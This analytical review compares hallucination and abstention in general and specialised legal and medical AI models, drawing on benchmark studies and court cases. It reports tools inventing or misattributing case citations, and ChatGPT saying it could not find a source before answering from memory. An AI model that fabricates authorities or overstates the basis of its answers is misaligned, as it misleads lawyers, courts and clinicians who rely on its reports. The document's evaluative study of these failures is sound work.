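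The overall index now rewards abstention, unlike most benchmarks OpenAI examined in 2025. Accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* contributes up to 10 of its 100 points, and avoiding hallucination contributes up to 5. A model that declined every question would get those 5 points, while one that answered every question wrongly would get none. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. This fits OpenAI's argument that developers respond to how tests are scored, though Google may have had other reasons to reduce guessing.

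### Results in law and medicine

When *AA-Omniscience* launched, no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All three are general models. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall, so a model's overall ranking is a poor guide to its reliability in one field.

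Developers of a medical or legal model could run the published sample of questions, but the results would not establish how their model compares in its own field. The original sample had 600 questions across all 42 topics, which Jackson and colleagues warn is too few for reliable results by domain.

Short factual questions also cover only part of professional work. In Harvey LAB-AA, another test on the Artificial Analysis site, models read case documents and write legal memos and other documents. Its 120 tasks come from 24 areas of legal practice. Three AI judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. A judge also gives no credit to work that fails any criterion, so a model that openly leaves a gap may score no better than one that invents something to fill it.

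### Medical models and unrelated general models

Many studies compare medical models with unrelated general models. The results can help a hospital choose a model, but they can't isolate the effect of medical training, because the models also differ in size, age and post-training.

The *AA-Omniscience* results suggest how large these other effects can be. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hallucination rate fell by about 39 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. A medical model with a 50% hallucination rate would look cautious compared with GPT-5.5 (86%) but not with Claude 4.5 Haiku (26%), so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about medical training depending on which general model they chose.

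Age differences are a particular problem when comparing models because general models improve quickly. The best net score on the original questions rose by about 39 points in ten months. A medical model built on a two-year-old general model could therefore score lower than a new general model even if its medical training had helped. This may explain much of BioMistral's shortfall against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Readable but Not Controllable*.

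Model size affects knowledge and abstention differently. A large general model may answer more medical questions correctly because it can store more facts, while a small medical model may have a lower hallucination rate because it declines to answer more often. Comparing them at the same coverage would show which gives more reliable answers, but not whether medical training caused the difference.

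## Evaluations of specialised legal and medical products

Tests of legal and medical products can show how often lawyers and doctors would receive a false answer. They can't isolate the effect of specialised training, because the products being compared also differ in their retrieval, instructions, filters and often their underlying model.

Outsiders often can't tell which model a product uses. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a tool for American lawyers, appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). The companies behind two leading medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, have not disclosed which base models they use or how they trained them, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

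### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both began selling AI assistants in late 2023 and made strong claims for them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested three products in spring 2024:

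- Lexis+ AI, which has access to LexisNexis's court decisions, statutes, regulations and commentary;
- Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches Westlaw's decisions, statutes and regulations;
- Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, which searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers.

They compared these with GPT-4 answering without access to retrieved documents. The 202 questions consisted of 80 on general legal research, 70 on differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 22 with false premises and 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the evaluation, so they could not select only those that produced errors.

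People with legal expertise graded every reply by hand. They first marked each reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and any false information made a reply incorrect. They then checked whether the sources cited in correct replies supported the main claims. A reply counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, a reply that correctly said the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

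A reply was "incomplete" if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or gave a correct answer without citing sources. To test the grading, another person graded 48 of the replies using only the written rules and reached the same verdict on 85.4%.

The last column below is calculated from the published figures, some of which are approximate:

| Product | Correct and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete replies |
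|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and almost half of those were wrong or cited the wrong source. Its low overall hallucination rate therefore came from low coverage. The last column somewhat overstates selective risk, because "incomplete" includes correct answers without citations as well as refusals.

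Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete replies to the small range of documents it could search. A collection of practice guides doesn't contain the answers to many questions about particular court decisions. Leaving those questions unanswered is sensible, but it doesn't make the tool's other answers reliable.

Westlaw's high hallucination rate may partly reflect the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

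#### The comparison with GPT-4

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the comparison favoured them. GPT-4 had no documents to consult and had been instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Some of its extra errors may have come from questions it would have declined without that instruction.

GPT-4 also answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters products. When those products answered directly, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, and only Lexis+ AI had a clearly lower hallucination rate than they did. Every legal product has a lower error rate than GPT-4 when errors are divided by all questions, but two of the three lose much of that advantage when errors are divided by answers given.

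If Westlaw's tool did run on GPT-4, the comparison is close to a test of one general model with and without a legal product built on it. In that case, it provides evidence about retrieval and product design, but almost none about training on legal text.

#### Real cases, false claims

Many of the errors involved real sources. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided on a point in *Robers v. United States*. It also presented a defendant's announcement as the view of the court, and claimed that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the case that had struck it down.

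LexisNexis called its citations hallucination-free, but meant only that they linked to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. A lawyer may also find a misread case harder to spot than an invented one, because checking that the case exists won't reveal the error.

The systems were most accurate on the false-premise questions, whereas in the later tests by Das and colleagues, legal systems usually hallucinated more often on such questions than on general ones. The kind of premise may explain the difference. One of the 22 questions from Magesh and colleagues asked for a case in which a pedestrian was charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. That premise is easier to doubt than a plausible but nonexistent duty under data protection law. A question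 about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, still misled Lexis+ AI, which named a real case by another judge.

#### How far the results still apply

The companies disputed the findings. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, reports that Thomson Reuters had found a lower rate in its own tests. It also notes that both companies have since released new products, with LexisNexis launching Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters a new CoCounsel in August 2025. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing while the researchers were testing it.

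The questions were also harder than a random sample of lawyers' searches. Magesh and colleagues wanted them to represent real research, but also to expose errors that retrieval was unlikely to prevent. The figures of 17% to 33% are therefore best read as results for three early products on difficult questions.

### ChatGPT against legal products in 2025

In the next large test, the general chatbot could also search. *VLAIR* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions from American law firms. The company collected the answers in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing which product had produced each one, and a group of practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI.

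ChatGPT and the legal products had the same average accuracy score, 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LegalTech Monitor, partly because their shorter answers omitted details that the graders expected. The legal products scored higher on the quality of their sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%. On questions that needed the latest guidance, however, ChatGPT's web search gave it better sources than the legal products, which often search only their own databases.

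These results suggest that much of the specialised products' earlier advantage came from being able to look things up. They do not show that ChatGPT's hallucination rate had fallen to the level of the specialised products. The graders could award partial credit for an incomplete answer, so a score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers contained something false. Vals AI published no separate hallucination rate.

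None of the products abstained often. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported that they could not find the right documents for 8 of the 200 questions, and Alexi did so for 2. Some of these replies still earned points. ChatGPT in particular would report that it could not find a judgment or law and then answer from memory. Technical faults left another four questions unanswered by Counsel Stack and three by Midpage.

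One question in the Vals AI evaluation accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction, which made it a small test of how the products handled a mistaken question. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers identified the mistake and answered under the correct law. Vals AI discovered the error too late to rerun the question and excluded it from the results.

The test provides limited evidence about legal products in general because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large company, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets any company withdraw its product before the results appear, so the published results may underrepresent products that do badly. Vals AI also has a commercial relationship with at least one of the participants. The questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed one of the harder steps in legal research.

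Thomson Reuters has since begun testing its newer product itself. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a company executive describes experienced lawyers reviewing CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. Such a test can help the company improve its product, but it can't replace an independent comparison, because the company chose the tasks and the standard.

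### Errors that reached court

Court cases show that newer legal products can still produce false citations. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. The judges became suspicious partly because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The briefs cited real authorities but attributed to them three quotations that none of them contained. They also misrepresented two earlier decisions on increasing sentences for defendants who led or supervised others. According to the main brief, the court had reversed such an increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The brief also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so.

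The lawyer told the court that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible disciplinary proceedings. It added that citing real authorities did not excuse him.

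CoCounsel's original developer, Casetext, claimed before its purchase by Thomson Reuters that the product "does not make up facts" because it would answer from reliable sources or not at all. The product has changed since then, but *Farris* shows that a later version did not always abstain when it lacked a real quotation. Abstaining may be harder when drafting a brief than when answering a question, since a persuasive brief is expected to quote supporting cases.

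A South African case bears more directly on narrow training. Lawyers for Northbound Processing, which wanted a court to order the release of a refining licence, submitted arguments citing cases that did not exist. One of the lawyers had used Legal Genius, a subscription tool that was presented as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. iAfrica reports that the judge found at least four fictitious citations and referred the junior advocate to the profession's regulator.

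The claim about training came from marketing, and many companies describe a general model with a specialist database as "trained on" that database. If the claim was true, the case is a clear example of a model trained on a selected corpus inventing law in its own field. Neither court case gives an error rate, because nobody counts the documents that lawyers prepare with these tools without incident.

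### General models ahead in a hospital's study

In medicine, two studies published within weeks of each other in 2026 reached opposite conclusions. The first appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. Eric Oermann and colleagues, mostly at the New York hospital group NYU Langone Health, compared two products that answer clinicians' questions, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

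The study had three parts. The first used 500 questions from MedQA, the collection of medical licensing questions. The second used 500 from HealthBench, which scores longer answers against criteria written by physicians. For the third, the researchers took 100 questions that doctors had put to a GPT model at NYU Langone. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The results come from Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the news site heise:

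| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led in all three parts, although Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by only three questions out of 500. On the doctors' questions, the two medical products did about as well as the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but their comments often mentioned that OpenEvidence and Google had left out safety-relevant information.

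None of these scores is a hallucination rate. On the doctors' questions, an answer could lose points for being false, incomplete or hard to follow, and the average combines all three.

#### Objections from the companies

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded that the journal retract the study and apologise. One of its objections was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and the general models may have seen the questions and answers in training. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem, and the researchers had added the 100 doctors' questions in response. A panel of three AI models graded answers in the benchmark part of the study, which may also have introduced bias.

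OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and that the study appeared after OpenEvidence declined. The researchers had first submitted the paper in December 2025. Oermann replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the institution and the journal required.

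The company behind UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce the results. The researchers had published their grading rules and some example questions, but not all 100. Keeping the rest private prevents future models from learning the answers, but critics cannot check whether those questions were fair.

Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought the doctors' questions were the most convincing part of the study. But Ghassemi also thought this kind of rating would favour the general models because they write more fluently. A medical product could therefore score lower even if its answers contained no more false statements.

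### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

The second study found the reverse. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. An AI model had lightly rewritten the questions to remove identifying details.

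A total of 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. For each pair, they chose which answer was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, or rated the two as about equal. They did not know which systems had written the answers.

The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, a difference of about 30 points. The remaining 40% were ties. In the main analysis, which averaged over all three rivals and showed physicians the answers without citations, the accuracy results were:

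| System | Accuracy win difference |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria. Its 24.7-point lead measures physicians' preferences and does not show how much more often it was right. A physician might prefer one of two correct answers, or the less serious of two errors. The study includes no count of answers that contained a false statement.

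Answer length may also have influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Physicians may have treated missing detail as inaccuracy, which would disadvantage a system that states only what it can support.

The physicians took a median of about two minutes to submit each comparison, which leaves little time to check two long answers against the medical literature. OpenEvidence's largest lead was 38.8 points, for source quality, even though these physicians could not see the citations and could judge only by the text, which might name a guideline. A fluent answer with a false detail could do well under these conditions.

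#### OpenEvidence's role in the study

The researchers are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company collected the questions, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded (1.8%) and 149 completed the evaluation. Those who responded may differ from other physicians. Just over half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style.

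Feng and colleagues fixed the analysis in advance, hid the systems' names from the statistician, and published the questions, answers and ratings. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, but it remained. These checks make it unlikely that loyal users alone produced the result, though the 98% who did not respond might have judged the answers differently.

The questions may also have favoured OpenEvidence. Doctors choose which questions to ask it, and its developers designed it for doctors. Rodman, for example, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases.

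### Why the medical studies disagree

In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that did better. Feng and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, since the NYU questions came from doctors using a hospital's version of ChatGPT. They also object that the earlier study used only 12 raters, all from one institution, and did not match them to questions in their specialties.

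The studies' results also differed on HealthBench, so the origin of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below each general model. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first, with an accuracy win difference of 14.1 points.

A likely reason is that the studies graded answers differently. HealthBench awards points for items on a fixed list, whereas the physicians in the second study used their own judgement to choose the better of two answers. Using AI models as graders may matter less than it seems. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system, though GPT-5.5 rated its own answers too highly. The systems also differed between the studies, because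 OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models and OpenEvidence may have changed without an announced version change.

A third study suggests that rankings depend heavily on the task. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 questions in Chinese. Eight were general models, and the other two were OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, which was developed for medicine. Baichuan-M4 scored highest overall, at 0.563 out of 1, followed by OpenEvidence at 0.449 and Kimi K3, a general model, at 0.446.

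OpenEvidence ranked seventh on cases that stated the clinical question and gave the necessary facts, but first on cases that presented a real laboratory report and left the system to work out the problem. All ten systems were nearly perfect on questions about guidelines. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a group, because they tested only two and had to use OpenEvidence through its website.

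Doctors have little other evidence to help them choose a system. Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### Refusals in medical products

The medical studies provide much less evidence about abstention than about which answers physicians preferred. In the comparisons by Feng and colleagues, raters had no separate way to mark a reply that properly declined to answer. A rater who preferred a confident wrong answer to an honest refusal would record a win for the wrong answer, especially on completeness.

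Zhao and colleagues' scoring also rewards guessing, because a system earns no points on a case whether it declines it or makes a safety-critical error.

In the *Nature Medicine* study, UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the 100 questions from doctors, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%, according to Dennstädt. These figures don't separate safety refusals from abstentions, and they don't show whether UpToDate would have answered the refused questions wrongly.

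The ranking could change depending on how refusals were scored. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, 1, then UpToDate's average of 3.17 means that its 81 answers averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. UpToDate would then have low coverage but good answers, and a doctor who could look elsewhere for the other 19 might reasonably choose it. If the average instead excludes refusals, UpToDate's answers scored lower than those of the general models.
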